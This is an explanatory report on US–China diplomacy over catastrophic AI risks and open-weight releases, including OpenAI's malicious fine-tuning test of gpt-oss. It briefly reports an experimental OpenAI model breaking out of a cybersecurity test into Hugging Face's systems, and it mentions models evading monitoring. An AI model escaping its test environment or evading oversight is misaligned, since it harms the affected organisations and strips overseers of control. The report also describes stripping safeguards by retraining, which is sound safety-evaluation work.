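# US–China Dialogue on Catastrophic Capabilities in Closed and Open-Weight AI Models

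## Open and closed AI models, and why releasing weights cannot be undone

In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). That year, Chinese companies published AI models close in ability to the best American ones, as files that anyone could download and keep. One question for the two governments is whether some models are too dangerous to publish this way. Much of the difficulty is that a company keeps control of a model it runs on its own servers but loses that control once it publishes the model's files.

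### What weights are

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT turns a question into an answer through a very long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers that control those calculations. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights determine how the model behaves afterwards, including whether it can write software and whether it declines a request for a poison recipe. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

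Users can access a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but developers rarely publish the training code and data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate term, although journalists and officials often say "open source".

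### What a developer can do after release

With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. People use the model through an app or through other companies' software, which connects to it through an API (a connection that lets programs use the model directly). Either way, each request goes to the developer, who can filter it before the model answers, filter the answer before it goes out, and record which account made the request.

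These service-side safeguards give the developer several ways to respond when something goes wrong. It can monitor many requests for patterns, such as one customer probing hospital networks. It can block a type of request or close the customer's account. If somebody finds a trick that gets past the filters, one fix on the server reaches every user at once. In the worst case, the developer can withdraw the model so that nobody outside the company can use it.

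None of this is foolproof. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that closed providers see little of what customers do with the answers, and that customers who pay to train a hosted model further can override its guardrails. Thieves could also copy the weights, and the result would resemble an open release that nobody had prepared for. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

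A developer releases an open model by uploading its weights, often to Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform hosts millions of models. Users download the weights and run them on their own or rented computers. Their requests don't pass through the developer, so it cannot monitor them or close anyone's account. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one. It can also delete the files from its own page, and the platform can take down other copies. Bengio and colleagues think such removals are a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. They do little to stop anyone who has already saved a copy from running it, altering it or posting it elsewhere.

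Tse and colleagues describe open release as "one-directional". A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Delaying release therefore keeps both options available and gives the developer time to test the model. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

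Irreversibility also makes the release of weights an international question. Weights posted in one country are available in all others within hours, whatever the laws there. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement from an international exchange among AI safety scientists, calls the management of open-weight misuse "a shared international interest".

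### Why safeguards come off

Some safeguards, such as the filters on a developer's servers, are separate programs and not part of the weights. Even if a developer publishes a filter alongside the model, the person running the model can leave it off.

Other safeguards are built into the weights. After the main training, developers usually train a model further to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of additional training is often enough to undo the safeguards, and that users sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting a model with harmless material. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model have tended to hide it instead.

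Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this, but one capable team can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. Hardware limits the risk more effectively, because the largest models need expensive machines to run or retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at a given time, to lie mainly with well-resourced groups.

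The most durable defence so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted later tampering ten times as effectively as safeguards that developers added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Filtering also can't stop a user from finding the missing material elsewhere and giving it to the model along with the question.

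### Catastrophic capabilities

A catastrophic capability is an ability that could help cause mass harm. The discussion centres on cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI, rather than on ordinary misuse such as spam or fraud.

- **Cyberattack.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research organisation's running list of its findings, has a plain example from October 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser had published security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to working attacks on the unprotected browsers, for about $1,000 each.
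- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The fear is of a model that coaches a person with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus or making a nerve agent. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.
- **Loss of control.** In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems, as Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, recounts.

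Open release clearly makes the dangers of misuse harder to contain. The case that it worsens loss of control is weaker. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and the model that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company that keeps its strongest models closed. But Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone who builds on an open model inherits its flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring, and that no one can fix every copy.

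### What open weights are good for

An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without an internet connection and without sending its data to anyone, which matters to a hospital with patient records. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. Outsiders can also inspect an open model for hidden flaws and check its developer's safety claims. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Scientists who could never afford to train a leading model can build on an open one.

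Open models are also usually cheaper. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face报告* that, according to Hugging Face, leading open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones in some uses. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of a word), against $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. List prices somewhat understate the cost of open models, since a company that hosts its own must pay for hardware and staff. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

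Open-weight models can also help defenders, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. The company first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Reuters. A filter that blocks attackers will often block defenders too, because both need to read the same code. Closed providers can partly address this by giving vetted defenders special access. A researcher told Hall that some providers do this for defensive work, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

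### Marginal risk and two kinds of threshold

To weigh these benefits against the dangers, a government has to estimate how much risk a particular release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. This is usually called marginal risk. For example, a new model adds little risk if it explains something no better than a search engine and last year's free model already do.

The idea is sensible but hard to apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) says it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones. Small increases in risk also add up. Each of ten successive releases might help an attacker only slightly more than the one before, and so pass the test, while the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

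A release threshold is the level of capability or risk above which a developer should not publish a model's weights. A relative threshold compares the model with those that already exist, while an absolute threshold, or red line, depends only on what the model could help someone do. Suppose two companies each build a model that can guide a novice to a working biological weapon. An absolute threshold forbids both from publishing. A relative threshold also forbids the first company from publishing, but if it does so anyway, the threshold then allows the second to publish, because its model adds nothing to what people can already download. One careless developer anywhere in the world can therefore weaken a relative threshold for everyone.

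In practice, developers combine fixed thresholds with comparisons to other models. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested them against a fixed level that the company labels "High" and against open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they gave the comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. One could argue instead that a fixed level is more valuable when a release cannot be undone, because it does not move with the competition.

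The framework by Tse and colleagues also has both elements. A developer suspends release of a model that crosses a red line, and below that line the amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the most capable closed models. They argue that the red line should be lower for open models than for closed ones. A closed model can be judged with its filters and monitoring in place, but an open model has to be judged by what a skilled group could get it to do once the safeguards are gone. The argument carries some extra weight because the framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, whose own releases would have to meet the stricter standard. Tse and colleagues add that the right level for the line depends on how well a society can defend itself, so the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable later.

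Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, spoke at China's main AI conference in the summer of 2026. According to Reuters, he said developers should evaluate open models, share the ones that are not too dangerous and "not share those above the threshold of risk".

### Who publishes the leading open models

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed it about three months behind the best closed models. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) described most capable open-weight models as Chinese, giving models from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba as examples.

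Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, while American models had 723 million. These figures reflect everyday use more than dangerous capability, since roughly three quarters of the downloads were of small models, with fewer than ten billion weights.

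*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Researchers at the labs want standing in the global AI community, and open releases earn it. The companies also hope that a large body of users will lead to sales of other products. Alibaba, for instance, sells cloud computing to firms that adopt Qwen. Once a few free models had succeeded, rivals felt pressure to match them. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models.

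American limits on chip exports play a less clear role. They have pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power, which also makes those models attractive to others. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, and publishing weights lets them reach customers through other companies' computers.

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source technology in AI since at least 2017, and it now presents open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua article published by Guangming Online, describes them as affordable tools for less developed countries. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before it became famous. They also warned that official enthusiasm might not last, and that a serious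 AI incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open releases quickly.

The strongest closed models are currently American and most of the strongest open ones are Chinese, so a limit on publishing weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. Can the two governments still agree that models above some level of capability should not be openly released? If so, where would the threshold lie, and what tests would both sides accept as showing that a model had reached it? Who would decide in a given case: the company that built the model, its own government, or a joint body of the two countries?

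## The official talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to November 2026

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a line for alerting each other to serious incidents. They had not agreed on any limit on publishing model weights. The talks began in 2024, stopped for two years, and then resumed, led by trade negotiators.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

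American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first government-to-government talks on AI. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the ministries that usually handle AI rules played a supporting part. Geopolitechs infers that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship.

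The meeting produced no joint statement and no project. The American side called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, including controls on chip exports. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing international rules on AI, which the United States did not endorse.

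Six months later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time leaders of the two countries had formally stated a limit on AI. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits this agreement to the Geneva talks, which had ended without visible results.

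The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and leaves room for AI elsewhere in the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. The commitment is also an easier promise than a limit on open weights would be, because it concerns each government's own arsenal. A threshold for releasing weights would bind private companies, to prevent misuse by people neither government controls.

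### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Official talks on AI risk then lapsed. According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was lukewarm about reviving them, and most of the negotiating on AI was about chips and computing power. Some prominent Chinese figures publicly pressed for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

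President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The official text, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), is two sentences long and gives the purpose as promoting AI's development and improving its governance. It contains no agenda, date or list of participants. The White House had already published a fact sheet on the visit but, Geopolitechs noted, had still not formally announced an AI dialogue.

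American officials described the agreement in television interviews instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He had just described a sharp jump in ability with Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google.

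Read literally, Bessent's aim covers open weights, since non-state actors can download them. He did not say whether he meant it that broadly or was thinking of something narrower, such as theft from the three companies he named, which keep their strongest models closed.

According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and planned to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" before spreading them to the world. Beijing was unlikely to welcome this. Cai Cuihong, who helps run an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that week that China would accept mutual exchanges on incidents and testing methods but would not join frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Cai was not speaking for the government. China's ambassador in Washington,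 Xie Feng, was friendlier, speaking before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety.

Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but said a moment later that "we want to have some guardrails".

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. A Fudan University analysis citing Reuters found that, in the meantime, the two countries' trade negotiating teams had taken over coordinating AI, mainly because they already met often and had a stable channel. According to the analysis, the dialogue would therefore probably lean towards trade and centre on export controls and the governance of models.

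### New York and Washington, September 2026

A few days before the talks opened, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and to keeping the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He added, "We expect our discussions to cover both open and closed weight models." *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) published the statement on 16 September. It is the only known official mention of open weights in connection with the talks. In the same week, China's Foreign Ministry called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI, pushed back against American AI companies that wanted to slow down, and warned against "fear-mongering".

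Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend. On Sunday 20 September, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer beside him, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

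The next few days left some doubt about whether China had accepted. On Monday, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On Thursday, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) listed points of consensus on tariffs and on new trade and investment councils, then added separately that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade consultation mechanism but the second overall, after Geneva. The ministry's statement did not mention an alert line.

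Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 and 25 September, during Xi's state visit, and the White House published the results late that Friday night in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to the passage on AI, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the White House, they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, but Chinese state media still call it artificial intelligence.

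Other remarks from the summit made the results sound more modest. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) reports that Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments". Asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Mills's outlet is minor, but Reuters also reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control.

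Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, then wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His position makes a standing international body with power over model releases hard to imagine under this administration, though it does not exclude deals between two governments, such as the one Washington had just made.

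### Shenzhen, November 2026

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the plans that people close to the Chinese negotiators had for the November round. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the post. The Chinese side wanted to work out a shared way of grading AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It also wanted rules for reporting incidents and a voice for other countries in the discussion. By 23 October officials were considering AI cooperation as something the leaders could announce in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

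Bessent presented the American plans on 10 November, in a speech at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, has the fullest quotations. Ambassador Xie also spoke at the dinner. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) summarises his remarks as a call for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, with nothing specific about testing models.

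Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for a guarantee that it "always remains under human control". Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence among the areas where the countries should cooperate more. At the wider APEC meeting that day, he opposed global AI regulation, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

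Bessent reported the only new AI result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general appeal for human control, and no military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

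BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions such a deal, so the claim needs better confirmation.

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. The Chinese and American accounts of Shenzhen describe no separate session on AI, and there is no known record of one elsewhere that month. On 24 November, a photo caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it or counted the leaders' conversation as the round.

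There is some reason to doubt that the two sides held a formal session on AI. On 19 November China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The ministry also speaks for China on the AI talks and had publicised the September session within days, so it would probably have announced another one. Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

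### What would set off an alert

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement on AI since the nuclear statement, but they have published almost nothing about how it works. The day after the summit, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

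Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned before the Beijing summit that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel for quick messages might prevent that, provided the country receiving the message believed it.

Officials have hinted at different but overlapping triggers for a report. Bessent first spoke of incidents that could affect national security. Yuyuan Tantian wrote of models that go out of control or escape, and 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), reporting on Bessent's September interview, also gave runaway AI agents as an example. The experimental OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had plainly escaped, so the Chinese description would seem to require a report. But an American official could reasonably have decided that a break-in at one New York company did not threaten national security, and sent no report.

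People close to the Chinese negotiators appear to see the problem. They want the two sides to agree on which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. They argue that without reports there will be no record of past cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. The United States has not responded to the idea of penalties, as far as the public record shows.

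According to EconoTimes, Bessent's idea is that each side should promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This is workable for closed models, whose developers may notice an incident first, but harder for open-weight models. If someone in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a hospital, China would probably hear about it from the victim.

An alert about an open model would also achieve less. Nobody can withdraw the model, so a warning mainly gives defenders time to patch their systems. That can help a good deal against a cyberattack but much less against a biological weapon. The channel therefore cannot replace a decision made before an open model is released.

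### Testing models before release

Bessent's November remark about exchanging testing practices is the closest any official has come to that earlier decision. It is in tension with Trump's statement, less than seven weeks earlier, that he would leave AI regulation exactly where it was.

The two are compatible if the exchange stays voluntary. American and Chinese testers could compare how they measure a model's hacking ability without either government requiring a company to do anything. Bessent seems to think this way. In May he stressed that everything the leading American companies had done with the government was voluntary, and that he did not want to stifle innovation.

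A release threshold would require more than shared tests, because at some point a company would have to hold back a model it wants to publish. Trump's position, taken at face value, rules out a new American law to require that. It would also be strange for Washington to ask Beijing for a legal limit on Chinese developers while refusing to impose one at home. Shared tests would still be useful to governments with no plans for a limit. If those governments later changed their minds, the tests would be hard to do without, because two countries that measure dangerous capabilities differently cannot tell whether a model has crossed a common threshold.

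The table sorts the main items by how firmly the two sides have committed to them.

| Item | Status in early December 2026 | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed, November 2024 | White House announcement |
| Government dialogue on AI | Agreed, May and September 2026 | Statements by both governments |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no published rules | White House fact sheet; also reported by 财新网 and Yuyuan Tantian |
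| Humans involved in major military decisions | Announced by the American side only | Bessent's interview of 20 November |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Expected by the American side | Bessent's speech of 10 November |
| Common grades of risk, with rules and deadlines for reporting incidents | Wanted by the Chinese side | People close to the negotiators, through Yuyuan Tantian |
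| Limit on releasing open weights | Absent | No official text found |

### Chips and the DeepSeek order

The talks have continued amid steady conflict over technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Afterwards Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" and said that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training models on the outputs of American ones to reproduce their abilities.

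In early November, days before China's annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products and services of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, from their systems and not to buy them. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times on People's Daily Online, mentions the order while arguing for more cooperation. It adds that Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its customers.

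The order restricts only what agencies may use. It does not stop DeepSeek from publishing models, or companies and private citizens in the United States from downloading the weights. It may protect government systems and data, but it does not prevent someone outside government from using the same model to write an attack.

It could still make a release limit harder to negotiate. A limit would mainly affect Chinese companies, and Washington has already restricted chips and removed a Chinese product on security grounds. Cai warned in May against making AI security an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian technology, and gave open-source models as one example. Washington would have to show that any limit it proposed applied equally to Amazon, OpenAI and anyone else who publishes weights.

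Trade negotiators know the disputes well, and the Fudan analysis reasonably argues that their regular contact makes the channel dependable. But they also have to settle tariffs and soybean trade. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng in Shenzhen that both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. That approach could delay talks on AI safety for a long time.

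In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent also said that attackers were already using dangerous Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which requires no agreement with China. A lead helps defenders who have access to the better model, but it is less help to a small hospital or a water company that is slow to install patches. It also gives China no reason to hold any models back.

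### Open weights in the official texts

None of the official statements described here limits open-weight release. The Foreign Ministry's announcement in May, MOFCOM's statement in September and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen do not mention open weights. The passages on AI that Stan and Berkowitz report from the September fact sheet do not mention them either. Bessent's statement to Axios shows that the American side expected to raise open models in New York, but neither government has said whether it did or how the Chinese side responded.

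The negotiators may have discussed open weights and kept it private, as diplomats often do with difficult topics, or they may have run out of time. Yuyuan Tantian's contacts said that the September session was very rushed and that the specific questions would have to wait for November. Their list for November also omits open weights, but its first item is a common definition of major risk, which any threshold would need.

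So far, companies and individual governments have made decisions about powerful models on their own. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI had to judge whether its first open-weight language models in more than five years were safe to publish.

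## OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss, August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were the company's first open language models since GPT-2, as Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights and fits on one high-end AI chip, while gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

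OpenAI postponed the release in July over safety concerns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated" (retired from use). When OpenAI released the weights in August, it also published a detailed account of how it had tested whether they were too dangerous to release.

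### Doing the attacker's work first

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's paper on the test, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that these figures describe only the model as released, while a determined attacker would retrain it first. The researchers therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model to try to make it as dangerous as they could, then measured the result. They call this malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model).

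OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. The model lost little general ability. OpenAI then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked, and ran it on the same system it uses for its own reasoning models. The biology version also practised searching the web. OpenAI did not release either version.

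OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could build one would have little use for gpt-oss. OpenAI did not try to make the model better at AI research, the third danger it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

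### OpenAI's "High" level

The researchers judged the altered model against a fixed level from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's definitions of High capability. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The biology and chemistry threshold is absolute, since its baseline is a fixed year and does not rise when someone publishes a better model. It is also loose, because, as the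 post points out, the definition doesn't specify whether a model must help one novice in ten thousand or all of them.

Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so the researchers used stand-in tests and compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, OpenAI's closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so if the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below High too.

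In biology, this left little room for error. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and was one of the test's outside reviewers, described o3 as close to the threshold.

### Results in biology

The four main biology tests covered written questions about how biological threats are made, practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves. The table compares the altered model with human experts and with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

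| Test | Expert mark | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
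| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Better than all three |

The first row shows why OpenAI altered the model before testing it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give any, but it beat the experts once OpenAI trained away the refusals.

In OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten knowledge and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. "Below o3" is therefore a fair summary of OpenAI's tests, but less so of SecureBio's.

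### Results in hacking

Retraining improved the model's hacking much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a score three percentage points below o3's.

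A harder test used five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without help.

The model failed because it misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools clumsily and dropped promising approaches too early. These weaknesses affect any long task on a computer, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix them. A later model could therefore become a much better hacker simply by getting better at long tasks.

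### Two arguments for release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion was one argument for release. The other was that gpt-oss added little biological capability beyond that of open models already available.

The absolute argument would hold even if there were no Chinese open models. But it depends on the threshold and the test both being sound, and a model below High can still do harm. For example, it might save a trained biologist a few weeks without bringing a novice close to making a weapon.

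The relative argument cannot show that the existing level is safe. The researchers did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same web tools, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. This makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the researchers did not know how dangerous a retrained Kimi K2 would be. If it had already crossed the High threshold, gpt-oss would have added only slightly to a risk that was already serious.

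At first the main comparison was with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the altered gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI found that they had caught up with the altered model. A few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked like more of an advance. OpenAI thus justified its release partly by pointing to Chinese releases, and a Chinese company could later have cited gpt-oss to justify its own.

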